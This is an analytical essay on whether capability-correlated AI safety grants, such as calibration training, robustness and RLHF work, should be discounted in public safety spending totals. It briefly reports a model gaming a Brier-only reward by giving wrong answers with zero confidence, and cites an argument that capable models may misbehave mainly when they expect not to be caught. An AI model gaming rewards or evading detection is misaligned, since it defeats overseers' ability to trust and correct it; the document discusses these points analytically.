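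Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call calibration "an orthogonal concern to accuracy", but their ImageNet results do not separate the two. Going from one network to ten improved the Brier score by 13% and reduced the error rate by 16%, so better accuracy could account for much of the improvement in the Brier score. Their experiment with handwritten digits gives stronger evidence about uncertainty. They trained networks on the digits and then showed them letters, for which no answer could be right. Larger ensembles spread their probabilities more evenly over the ten digits, as they should, while a rival method sometimes still made confident predictions.

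An ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the computation of one, which a developer could use for a larger network instead. According to *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), a single larger network can match an ensemble's gains in accuracy and uncertainty estimates. If so, an ensemble resembles model C in the 2022 argument, because ordinary scaling would have improved safety about as much.

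### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers now train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, so nothing in the training discourages overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, although it solved only about 40% of the problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise reports that training raised the probabilities models gave to both right and wrong answers.

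Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to correct this. Their method, RLCR, has the model state a confidence q with each answer and pays

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is q = p, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right.

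Without the first term, a, the expected reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when p is either 0 or 1. A model can therefore earn a perfect reward by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports this behavior in a small Qwen model. When trained on the Brier score alone, the model got 0% of medium-difficulty questions right, with an expected calibration error of 0.005. When correctness was added to the reward, it got 63.2% right, but its calibration error was higher, at 0.042.

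Ren and colleagues recommend replacing the Brier score with calibration error, even for comparing methods on one model. Reporting accuracy alongside either metric would have identified the useless model, but switching to calibration error would not have.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one version on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA so that the model would often have reason to be unsure.

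| Training and test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same task | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved in every row, while accuracy rose in one and fell in three, mostly by small amounts. RLCR is therefore close to model B, which is safer at the same level of capability.

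That verdict depends on the baseline. Before any reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA was 39.7%. RLCR raised it by 22 points, but so did training with the ordinary reward, so comparing RLCR with the original model would wrongly credit the gain to calibration research. To isolate the effect of a calibration reward, the fixed-model test needs a baseline trained the same way except for that reward.

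The aim of the project was mainly reliability, with medicine and law as the examples, and DARPA partly funded it.

### Whether calibration training costs accuracy

Others have found that RLCR lowers accuracy on hard problems. Ma and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and with their own method, DCPO, on five sets of mathematics problems. In each case, the model stated its confidence in words.

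| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 25.8% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary reward | 57.4% | 40.0% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 32.8% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 41.6% | 0.128 |

The drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024 amounts to about two problems, since the test has only 30. The average loss was 0.9 points. RLCR's average was also 3.9 points below the 60.4% of an ordinarily trained model whose confidence the researchers read from its internal probabilities instead of asking the model to state it. On a programming test, RLCR lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 26.7%.

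Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident, the calibration part of the reward pushes it away from answers it is confident in. Those answers are also more likely to be right, so accuracy falls. This explanation is consistent with the proof by Damani and colleagues, which shows that the best possible result under their reward is both accurate and calibrated. The conflict arises in the individual steps of training, which may never reach that result.

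DCPO avoids the conflict between accuracy and calibration by rewarding a response's reasoning only for correctness and its stated confidence only for calibration. In a version without this separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258. The trade-off therefore seems to come at least partly from how researchers combine the two goals.

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found a trade-off. Changing the weight of the Brier term traded accuracy against calibration and did not consistently improve both. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), the Brier score had tracked accuracy almost perfectly across models, but during this training run accuracy under RLCR peaked at around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving. This is possible under the formula for refinement,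 because a calibrated model that is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24, while one that is right only 20% of the time has a better score of 0.16.

Developers can also estimate a language model's confidence separately, without changing its answers. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. This reduced calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.07 with no change in accuracy, but the error on unfamiliar datasets was still 0.24. Ma and colleagues used a small classifier, which barely reduced calibration error on AIME 2024, from 0.370 to 0.363.

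### Using confidence to improve reasoning

Some research uses a model's confidence to raise its accuracy. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method for training models without correct answers. It rewards a model only for its own certainty, measured by how strongly the model concentrates its probabilities on a few possible next words. They used it to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems.

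| Test | Before training | Intuitor | Training with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward and also improved results on mathematics and science benchmarks. Both projects aimed to improve performance. Their rewards favour confident answers, right or wrong, which is close to the opposite of calibration training.

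Intuitor's gains may not last. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued its training in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, two of three models' accuracy on held-back mathematics problems eventually fell to zero while their certainty kept rising. Their alternative, SIF, samples several responses to each question and compares them at several levels of certainty, from the most certain words to the least. A response earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others across enough of these levels. Average accuracy over 12 reasoning benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 39.2% on a small mathematics model, but only from 24.7% to 26.2% on a Llama model. This paper, too, was research on performance, although much of it concerned the difference between being confident and being right.

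Confidence can also help select an answer after training. Suppose a model attempts a problem five times. Three attempts give answer A with 30% confidence each, and two give answer B with 80% confidence each. A plain majority vote selects A, but a vote weighted by confidence selects B, by 1.6 to 0.9. When Damani and colleagues weighted their RLCR-trained model's votes by confidence, accuracy was higher than with plain majority voting. RLCR had little effect on the accuracy of single answers, but it made the model more capable when it could try several times. A test of single answers would miss this capabilities externality.

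Good calibration does not guarantee this benefit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a model that makes two guesses at a question, one right and one wrong, and assigns 50% confidence to each. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help choose between the guesses. Confidence improves selection only if it distinguishes good from bad answers to the same question, whereas calibration training mostly teaches a model which questions it is likely to get right. Even so, in the paper's experiments, selecting answers by the trained confidence worked better than majority voting.

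Much of the work on selecting answers has no safety aim. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) discards low-confidence attempts, and can stop them early, to raise accuracy and save computation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) weights votes by the evidence that a search agent retrieves. It describes using confidence from a model's internal probabilities as the dominant approach to weighted voting.

*Believe Your Model* (2026) has "Confidence Calibration" in its subtitle, but its purpose is to make the final vote more accurate, which makes it capabilities research. Temperature scaling is also calibration research, but it cannot make a model more accurate. An analyst can therefore learn little from the word "calibration" in a grant's title about whether the work advances capabilities. The analyst has to find out whether the method changes the model's answers or only its stated confidence, and whether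 the researchers judge success by calibration error, accuracy, or a Brier score that combines the two.

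## Whether a high correlation justifies a discount

Robustness and calibration methods had very different effects on general performance. Discounting a whole research line because its benchmarks correlate with general capabilities therefore requires an argument that holds regardless of how any one method affected performance. Ren and colleagues provide most of that argument in their advice on what to research.

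1. A safety benchmark correlates highly with general capabilities, so the property it measures improves as models become more capable.
2. AI companies already pay to make models more capable, and they would do so without public grants.
3. A public grant for work on that property therefore adds little safety.
4. A total for safety spending should count each grant according to the safety it adds.
5. The grant should therefore count for less than its full value.

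The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which is easy to overlook. If a government spends a million dollars on a safety grant that adds little safety, it has still spent a million dollars on safety.

The argument is a sensible way to decide where the next grant should go, but a poor reason to reduce a figure for past spending. A spending total does not measure added safety, and premises 1 and 3 are true of only some of the work that shares a benchmark.

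### The case for discounting

Ren and colleagues borrow the idea of a "bitter lesson" from AI research in general. As computing power gets cheaper, methods designed to get more performance from a fixed amount of it tend to do worse than methods that make good use of more. Researchers may therefore spend years fixing a problem that larger models don't have. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should look for flaws that will remain or emerge in future models, and give less attention to those that scaling is likely to remove.

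Hendrycks and Mazeika had reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by asking where one more researcher would make the most difference. Extra effort achieves less on a crowded problem, and general capabilities research is extremely crowded. They also argue that safety researchers don't need to advance capabilities themselves to study the dangers of advanced systems, because the rest of the field will advance them anyway and safety researchers can then use the results.

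adamk and colleagues add a reason for urgency. If AI systems begin to automate AI research, developers may set aside only a small amount of computing power for safety, and it would be a waste to spend it on goals "roughly equivalent to maximizing intelligence". The same thought applies to public money. A safety budget does the most good if it buys what the market will not supply.

Ren and colleagues also point out that greater capability raises the risk of misuse. Yu and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is far more knowledgeable and coherent than GPT-2, but one may judge it less safe because, unlike GPT-2, it could help with weapon design.

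Premise 2 limits the danger from a grant that raises capability as much as it limits the benefit. If companies would have produced the extra capability anyway, the grant did little to bring the danger closer. If they would not have, the grant may have added danger, but it also added whatever safety came with that capability. An analyst who argues for a larger discount because of the danger therefore has to make the same assumption about what companies would have done when valuing the grant's benefits and its harms.

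### Whether scaling improves the property or only the score

Premise 1 holds only if the benchmark measures the property, which is hard to achieve. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning, tend to rank models similarly, but benchmarks with the same safety label often do not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests with the same label varied widely and were often near or below zero. The median correlation between the agent-safety benchmarks in *Safety, or Just Capability?* was also low, at 0.22.

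A concept such as bias may have several dimensions, so Desai and colleagues do not blame poor design. If bias does have several dimensions, a high correlation between capabilities and scores on one bias test is evidence about only one of them. An analyst who picked another test could reach the opposite conclusion about the same grant.

Reliability is a useful case because one might expect it to improve more or less automatically with capability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on general assistant tasks and in simulated customer service. They designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For consistency, they ran each task five times, took the share of successes p, and averaged (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents can both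 have an accuracy of 80%, but one that solves every task four times out of five has a consistency of 0.36, while one that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a consistency of 1.

Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the general assistant tasks. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. But calibration improved noticeably, and the newest leading models broke customer service rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, far less often than older models did. Premise 1 therefore holds for only some parts of reliability, and an analyst who knew only that a grant was for "reliable AI" could not tell which parts it concerned. The evidence is limited, since one of the two benchmarks had only 26 usable tasks and each model ran in a single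 agent set-up per benchmark.

#### Common mistakes and rare failures

Rabanser and colleagues leave rule violations out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Safety benchmarks that report only an average have the same weakness.

Hendrycks and Mazeika express reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where

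k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 99% is two nines and 99.99% is four. Suppose one model has three nines and another has four. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the three-nines model would fail 0.5 questions on average and the four-nines model 0.05, so each would get full marks more often than not. Over a billion requests, however, the three-nines model would fail a million times and the four-nines model 100,000 times. The benchmark's correlation with capability might come entirely from weaker models that fail 10 to 40% of the questions. It would then be no evidence that scaling adds the third or fourth nine.

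Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that most machine-learning research improves average performance, whereas alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the right goals, mainly want to prevent the worst behaviour. That behaviour may be very rare and may occur mostly when a model expects nobody to detect it. Ngo compares the situation to cybersecurity. In principle, ordinary software engineers could build secure systems as part of their normal work, but in practice a system is seldom highly secure unless some team makes security its main priority.

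A defender of premise 1 can reply that more capable models may make fewer rare mistakes as well as fewer common ones. This is plausible for mistakes that come from ignorance, but much less so for misbehaviour that depends on escaping detection, because a more capable model should be better at judging when it would be caught. Ngo also leaves open whether methods that prevent the worst behaviour of today's models will work on stronger ones, so doubts about scaling don't prove that a grant for such methods would do better.

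#### Scores and harm

A safety score can improve with capability while the harm people care about does not fall. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for known risks with predetermined triggers, and only two test for entirely unforeseen ones. A trend in scores on tests of known risks is poor evidence about the new risks that come with new abilities.

The amount of harm also depends on how models are used. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of harmful request by how common such requests are. Multiplying the result by the total number of requests gives the expected number of failures. Suppose that better models reduce the failure rate from 5% to 2% but attract ten times as many requests, with the same share of harmful ones. The number of failures would quadruple even though the score improved.

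These objections show that premise 1 needs separate evidence for each property, but it may still hold for some. A high correlation is a good reason to expect improvement in a property such as answering exam questions correctly, where the score is close to what people care about.

### Whether companies would have supplied the safety anyway

Companies spend enormous sums on capability, but they spend it on their own systems, and public grants often concern other systems. Ngo uses the term "applications research" for work that improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far. He thinks most machine-learning research is of this kind, and is therefore neither alignment nor capabilities research. A grant for tumour detection at unfamiliar hospitals might be an example, since larger chatbots will not necessarily help with it.

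Targeted work can also make differential progress on a safety property that improves with scale, by improving it more than scaling alone would. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes capability and safety gains as only partially correlated. It reports that fine-tuning aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general scaling alone would predict.

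Timing also matters, because if scaling would solve a problem in five years and a grant solves it now, the grant adds five years of safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue for building in safety early, citing a report for the US Department of Defense that estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. Adding a safety feature late may be expensive or impossible.

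A 2025 forum post, *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, makes a similar argument about cost. Sustained research helped cut the price of solar power from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and the post predicts that early investment will likewise make safety techniques cheaper. It lists ten techniques often described as safety measures that improved performance, and argues that companies will adopt such techniques to compete. If so, a link with capability makes a safety method more likely to reach products.

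Companies have a reason to invent techniques that pay for themselves, so public funding may only have produced such a technique sooner. But companies often adopt ideas that they would not have developed themselves, especially if the early research was slow or uncertain. An analyst would need to know which of these happened, and can't determine that from the size of the industry's budget or from the correlation.

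### When safety research caused the correlation

A correlation describes existing models, which already incorporate the results of earlier safety research. That research is one example of a third factor that can affect both scores, but it has a particular consequence for grants.

Suppose four models of increasing capability all score about 50 on a safety test. A team then uses a public grant to develop a training method that works better the more capable the model is, and every developer adopts it. After retraining, the four models are no more capable than before, but they score 55, 65, 75 and 85. The method has raised the capability correlation from about zero to 1. An analyst relying on the new correlation would give the grant the largest possible discount, although none of the improvement would exist without it.

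This team did excellent work by Ren and colleagues' standard, because it made safety improve with scale. In a comment on the post by adamk and colleagues, shash42 gave a realistic example. If developers adopted techniques such as unlearning, which removes hazardous knowledge from a model, the negative correlation between WMDP safety and general capabilities could become positive. A grant for unlearning research would then count in full until the research succeeded and be discounted afterwards.

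Something like this may already have happened with AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues think developers deliberately trained recent models for calibration and safe behaviour, because both improved while consistency hardly did. They have no direct evidence from the developers, but their inference fits the earlier finding that ordinary reinforcement learning made a small Qwen model overconfident, which suggests that better calibration does not come automatically with better reasoning.

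Ren and colleagues have a good reply about future funding. They say researchers can move on to other problems once a widely used technique makes robustness improve with scale. The same correlation can therefore be both a reason to stop funding a line of research and a sign that the earlier funding worked. An analyst of past grants cannot tell from the correlation alone whether safety research or scaling produced it. Finding out requires comparing models trained with and without the method.

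#### The dispute over RLHF

It can be hard to assign credit, as with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's preferences. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recounts how researchers concerned with safety applied RLHF to language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He argues that it did a lot to make chatbots usable and so speed up the whole industry. As evidence, he cites OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

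Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, disagrees about its importance. By Ngo's account, Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. If he is right, RLHF brought little capability that would not have arrived soon anyway, whereas on Ngo's view it brought a lot, along with the risks that Ren and colleagues describe. The value of a grant for early work on RLHF would depend on which of them is right, and Chatbot Arena's 62.1% correlation with capability doesn't show that.

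### Two grants with the same correlation

An invented example shows what a correlation leaves out. Two teams each receive $1 million to make a medical chatbot safer, and both report results on a 1,000-question benchmark whose scores have a correlation of 0.80 with general capabilities. Current models get 100 questions wrong; 99 of those answers contain minor mistakes, and one recommends a dangerous dose.

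The reasoning team removes 40 of the minor mistakes a year before ordinary progress would have. The dosage team removes the one dangerous answer, which would otherwise have remained for another five years.

The results below assume that people ask the chatbot these 1,000 questions once a year and that the dangerous answer does 500 times as much harm as a minor mistake.

| | Reasoning team | Dosage team |
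|---|---|---|
| Grant | $1 million | $1 million |
| Benchmark score before and after | 90.0% to 94.0% | 90.0% to 90.1% |
| Harm prevented per year | 40 units | 500 units |
| Years before ordinary progress catches up | 1 | 5 |
| Total harm prevented | 40 units | 2,500 units |
| Amount counted after a discount of 64% | $360,000 | $360,000 |

Squaring the correlation gives the same 64% discount for both grants, although the dosage team prevented more than 60 times as much harm as the reasoning team. Judging the grants by benchmark score would also be misleading, because it would favor the reasoning team, which improved the score 40 times as much.

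Other assumptions would change the result. If the dangerous answer did only five times as much harm as a minor mistake, the dosage team would have prevented 25 units of harm in total, less than the reasoning team. The comparison depends on how serious the failures are and how long they would have lasted, and the correlation doesn't measure either.

### Added safety and money spent

An estimate of added safety does not belong in a spending total, even if the estimate is perfect. If a city buys a fire engine for $1 million, it has spent $1 million on fire safety, even if a fall in smoking would have prevented most of the fires anyway. An analyst can report separately whether the engine was a good purchase, but discounting the price to reflect that judgment produces a number that measures neither what the city spent nor what it gained.

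Anyone who accepts premise 4 must apply it to every grant, including those whose benchmarks do not track capability. A project on detecting deception that finds nothing useful adds little safety, so it would count for almost nothing. A project that a private foundation would otherwise have funded would also count for less. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), for example, was a $20 million programme that NSF ran with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. To count it by added value, an analyst would have to guess what the two funders would have done without NSF. A total that discounts correlated work but counts failed or redundant uncorrelated work in full applies the premise inconsistently.

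Added value is also hard to trace. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it simplistic to require that all work show a direct reduction in risk. Accidents in complex systems have many contributing causes, and research can help indirectly, for example by making safety features cheaper or by improving the tools operators use to monitor a system. These effects rarely appear in a funded paper's benchmark score.

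People use spending totals to judge whether governments do enough about AI safety, and a total inflated by ordinary capability research would mislead them. This is a reason to leave out projects that are not safety research, but it does not justify counting only 36% of a project that is. An analyst needs a definition of safety research to decide which projects to leave out, and the researchers who have proposed definitions disagree.

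### Where researchers draw the line

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give the most inclusive answer. They argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, which covers bias and privacy as well as catastrophes. Yu and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a project can serve several purposes and belong to several fields, so research that aims to prevent harm is safety research even if it also makes a better product.

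Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety still excludes some work that governments call trustworthy AI. For example, a project might explain an automated decision only because the person it affects deserves an explanation, not to reduce future harm. Another might seek only justice for people an AI system has already harmed. The correlation test would not identify such work, since neither aim has any obvious connection with capability.

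Ren and colleagues define AI safety much more narrowly, as a set of research goals that are empirically separable from general capability advances. On this definition, work whose only result is a higher score on a capability-correlated benchmark hardly counts as safety research, so the question of a partial discount scarcely arises. They disagree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about purpose as much as fact. Ren and colleagues want to direct a small field's effort to where it is most needed, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept that explains what the field's work has in common and helps to reduce harm of every kind. Adding up public spending is closer to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's task, because it requires asking what the money was for.

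NSF took a position between the two by excluding from its funding call projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better standard performance. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which aims to prevent harm by any ordinary standard. Exclusion from a funding programme therefore does not show that the agency thinks the work is not safety research.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, reject the separation between safety and competence for AI agents. They count an agent's action as aligned only if it accomplishes what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted and obeys no instruction planted by an attacker. By this definition, an agent that refuses a harmless task fails on safety as well as usefulness. Developers often accept some loss of capability to make a model safer, but Li and Zhao call this "alignment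 tax" an artefact of scoring agents only on whether they refuse or comply. If competence is part of safety, some correlation between the two follows from the definition and is no reason to discount the research.

#### Judging by aims or by effects

In a 2024 post, Ngo proposes that people use "alignment" and "capability" to describe properties of AI systems, not to sort research by its effects. Discoveries often have uses that nobody foresaw, and researchers who disagree about the dangers of AI also disagree about which effects are good. Both problems apply to premise 4, since an analyst who measures research by the safety it adds has to predict its effects and decide how good they are.

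A commenter on the post preferred to define alignment research by the researchers' main goal, which would be to make AI systems aligned. Ngo objected that funders would then reward people for professing the right motives. He gave the example of Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into how neural networks work internally. Ngo believes Olah is motivated by both curiosity and concern about AI, in proportions that nobody can measure. The commenter agreed that grantmakers should judge a proposal by how useful the research seems, not by the applicant's intentions.

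This exchange has limited bearing on how to count past grants. A project's aim is different from a researcher's motive. A proposal to stop a medical chatbot from recommending dangerous doses has a safety aim even if the researcher only wants the salary. An analyst can check that aim against the planned experiments, which is easier than predicting the project's effects on the whole industry.

#### Researchers who doubt the distinction

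Some researchers think the distinction between safety and capability research is misleading, though their reasons conflict. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would provide, including the power to create dangerous technologies, even if no system escaped human control. He says much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards those catastrophic capabilities. On his view, a safety aim does not make research beneficial, and the misuse risk that Ren and colleagues describe could outweigh its benefits.

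Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, agrees that technical safety advances can make humanity less safe. But in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), he also says that faster progress could sometimes make humanity safer. If developers built powerful AI late, they might have so much spare computing power that AI would advance abruptly, whereas earlier progress might be more gradual. Anyone who accepts this possibility cannot assume that a capability gain always justifies a discount.

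Ngo's 2026 post rejects that kind of reasoning. He argues that people at AI companies repeatedly used the worry about spare computing power to justify acceleration, and always found some other bottleneck that would supposedly limit the damage. He now thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He also distrusts claims that a project will advance safety more than capability, and compares people who make them to an investor who knows the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Such judgments depend on what everyone else will do, and people easily persuade themselves of the answer that suits them.

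Ngo's warning is about choosing research, and he does not discuss spending totals. But a discount based on how much safety a grant adds requires the same kind of judgment about what companies and other researchers would have done without it. Well-informed people still disagree about that for RLHF, one of the most closely studied techniques in the field. For an ordinary university grant, an analyst would usually have only an abstract, a few papers and a benchmark score.

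## Rules for counting research that also advances capabilities

A counting rule is a stated procedure for deciding how much of a grant's value to count as safety spending. An analyst can apply one with only an abstract, a few papers and a benchmark score. There are five obvious candidates. The label rule counts every grant that the agency calls trustworthy AI. The threshold rule excludes any grant whose benchmark correlates too strongly with general capabilities, while the weighting rule counts a smaller share as that correlation rises. The stated-route rule counts a grant if its proposal explains how the work would make AI systems safer, other than by making them better at everything. The two-line rule counts all the money and reports the capability-linked part separately.

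Five hypothetical grants of $1 million each, all of which the agency labels trustworthy AI, show how much the results can differ. The correlations come from Ren and colleagues, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Grant and benchmark | Capability correlation | Label | Threshold of 40% | Weighting | Stated route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network for unusual photographs (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
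| Adjusting a model's confidence without changing its answers (Brier score) | 95.5% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Removing biosecurity knowledge from a model (WMDP) | −87.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Defence against jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tool that helps doctors catch a model's wrong diagnoses (no benchmark) | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.13 | 4.00 |

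The two-line rule would report $5 million, of which $2 million is capability-linked if the analyst draws the line at a correlation of 40%.

### Counting by label

The label rule needs only the agency's own categories or a keyword search. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer, whatever their opinions about AI. When the rule errs, it usually counts too much. For example, NIST's definition of trustworthy AI covers accuracy, so an agency can legitimately apply the label to the photographs project.

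Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research by default, even if it would pass for ordinary capability work had someone else done it. An analyst who sorts grants by laboratory would make the same assumption when calculating the total.

### Counting by correlation

The threshold rule requires a benchmark for every grant and a correlation for every benchmark. It treats all grants alike and catches the most obvious cases, such as a team that raises its ImageNet-A score by training a larger network. But it excludes a grant entirely, regardless of the method. In the table, it excludes the calibration project, although the project's method cannot make a model more capable.

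The analyst must also choose the threshold. The correlations for Chatbot Arena (62.1%) and AdvGLUE (65.5%) fall between the two thresholds that Ren and colleagues use (40% and 67.5%), so the choice determines whether grants for that work count in full or not at all. A 40% threshold also puts the cutoff in the middle of the scale, where the measured correlations are least certain.

The weighting rule avoids the sudden drop. With ρ for the capability correlation,

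amount counted = grant × (1 − ρ²) if ρ is positive

amount counted = the whole grant if ρ is zero or negative

This formula is an illustration, not an established standard, and Ren and colleagues do not propose it. It is appealing because 1 − ρ² is the share of the variation in the safety ranking that capability does not explain. A grant with a correlation of 39% counts at 85% of its value and one with 41% counts at 83%, whereas a 40% threshold would count the first in full and drop the second.

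Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so without the exemption for negative values the biosecurity grant would count at only 23%. The reason for the discount is that ordinary progress will supply the safety anyway. A negative correlation suggests that it will not, so public money may have more to add there. Even when research is exempt, the analyst has to check that the method did not simply damage the model.

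The main fault of the weighting rule is false precision. The formula takes a share of the variation between models and applies it to a sum of money, but no part of a $1 million grant corresponds to the 64% that a correlation of 0.80 removes. Even QuALITY, which has one of the better-measured correlations in the 2024 analysis, has an interval of 0.73 to 0.96, so a grant that used it could count at anywhere from 8% to 47% of its value.

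### Counting by the stated route to safety

To apply the stated-route rule, an analyst has to read the proposal, or at least the abstract, and judge how the project is supposed to make AI systems safer. The rule can distinguish between two teams that use the same benchmark in different ways, and it also works for research without a benchmark. However, a grant with a convincing plan counts in full even if the research produced only a more capable model.

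NSF wrote such a rule into Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, its 2023 call for proposals on the safety of systems with machine-learning components. The agency planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four.

The call ruled out proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better standard performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. This exclusion depends on what causes the safety gain, so a project that improved safety by other means could qualify even if it also made the model better at other things. The call also invites methods that improve performance by changing a system's internal logic. It lists unjustified confidence on unfamiliar data among the failures to be prevented, so a calibration project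 could fit even if it reported a Brier score.

NSF required applicants to support their safety claims in separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation, and returned proposals without review if one was missing. In the rationale, applicants explained in plain language what safety meant for their system and why it mattered. The safety plan set out the conditions under which the system should be safe and techniques for establishing how safe it was. For validation, applicants proposed simulations, prototypes or tests on working systems, and larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system. An outside analyst may see only the abstract of a successful proposal, and so has much less information than NSF's reviewers did.

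The NSF call separately excludes research on defence against adversaries. Much of that work would easily pass a correlation test, since Ren and colleagues found no strong link between capability and resistance to jailbreaks or gradient attacks. NSF may have left the area to its computer security programmes. An analyst can use the call's clause about standard performance without adopting this exclusion.

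#### What NSF funded

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes the part played by the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory in the new programme.

Most of the project summaries describe a way to improve safety that doesn't depend on general performance. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to detect data outside the normal range, and one at Princeton planned a supervisor that would watch a robot and intervene when necessary. A University of Virginia project tests self-driving software against rare traffic situations and then repairs the failures, but a keyword search could easily misclassify it as work on deliberate attacks because its title includes "Adversarial".

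The summary of a project at the universities of Illinois and South Carolina is harder to classify. The project aims to design autonomous systems that can adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles. That should prevent accidents, but a robot that copes with new obstacles is presumably also better at its job. Under the stated-route rule, this grant counts in full because avoiding accidents is part of the plan, not a by-product of higher scores on standard tasks.

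At least one award appears to date from the second round. CPS-VO, an online community for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists a George Mason University project on testing and repairing self-driving software in near-collisions, funded from October 2024 to September 2027. NSF now marks the programme as archived. Since Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures supplied part of the money, an estimate of public spending should leave out their share of these awards.

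### Scope clauses in newer programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. It launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million. The first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Applications are closed. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives summer 2026 as the expected reopening date, but the project's main page describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

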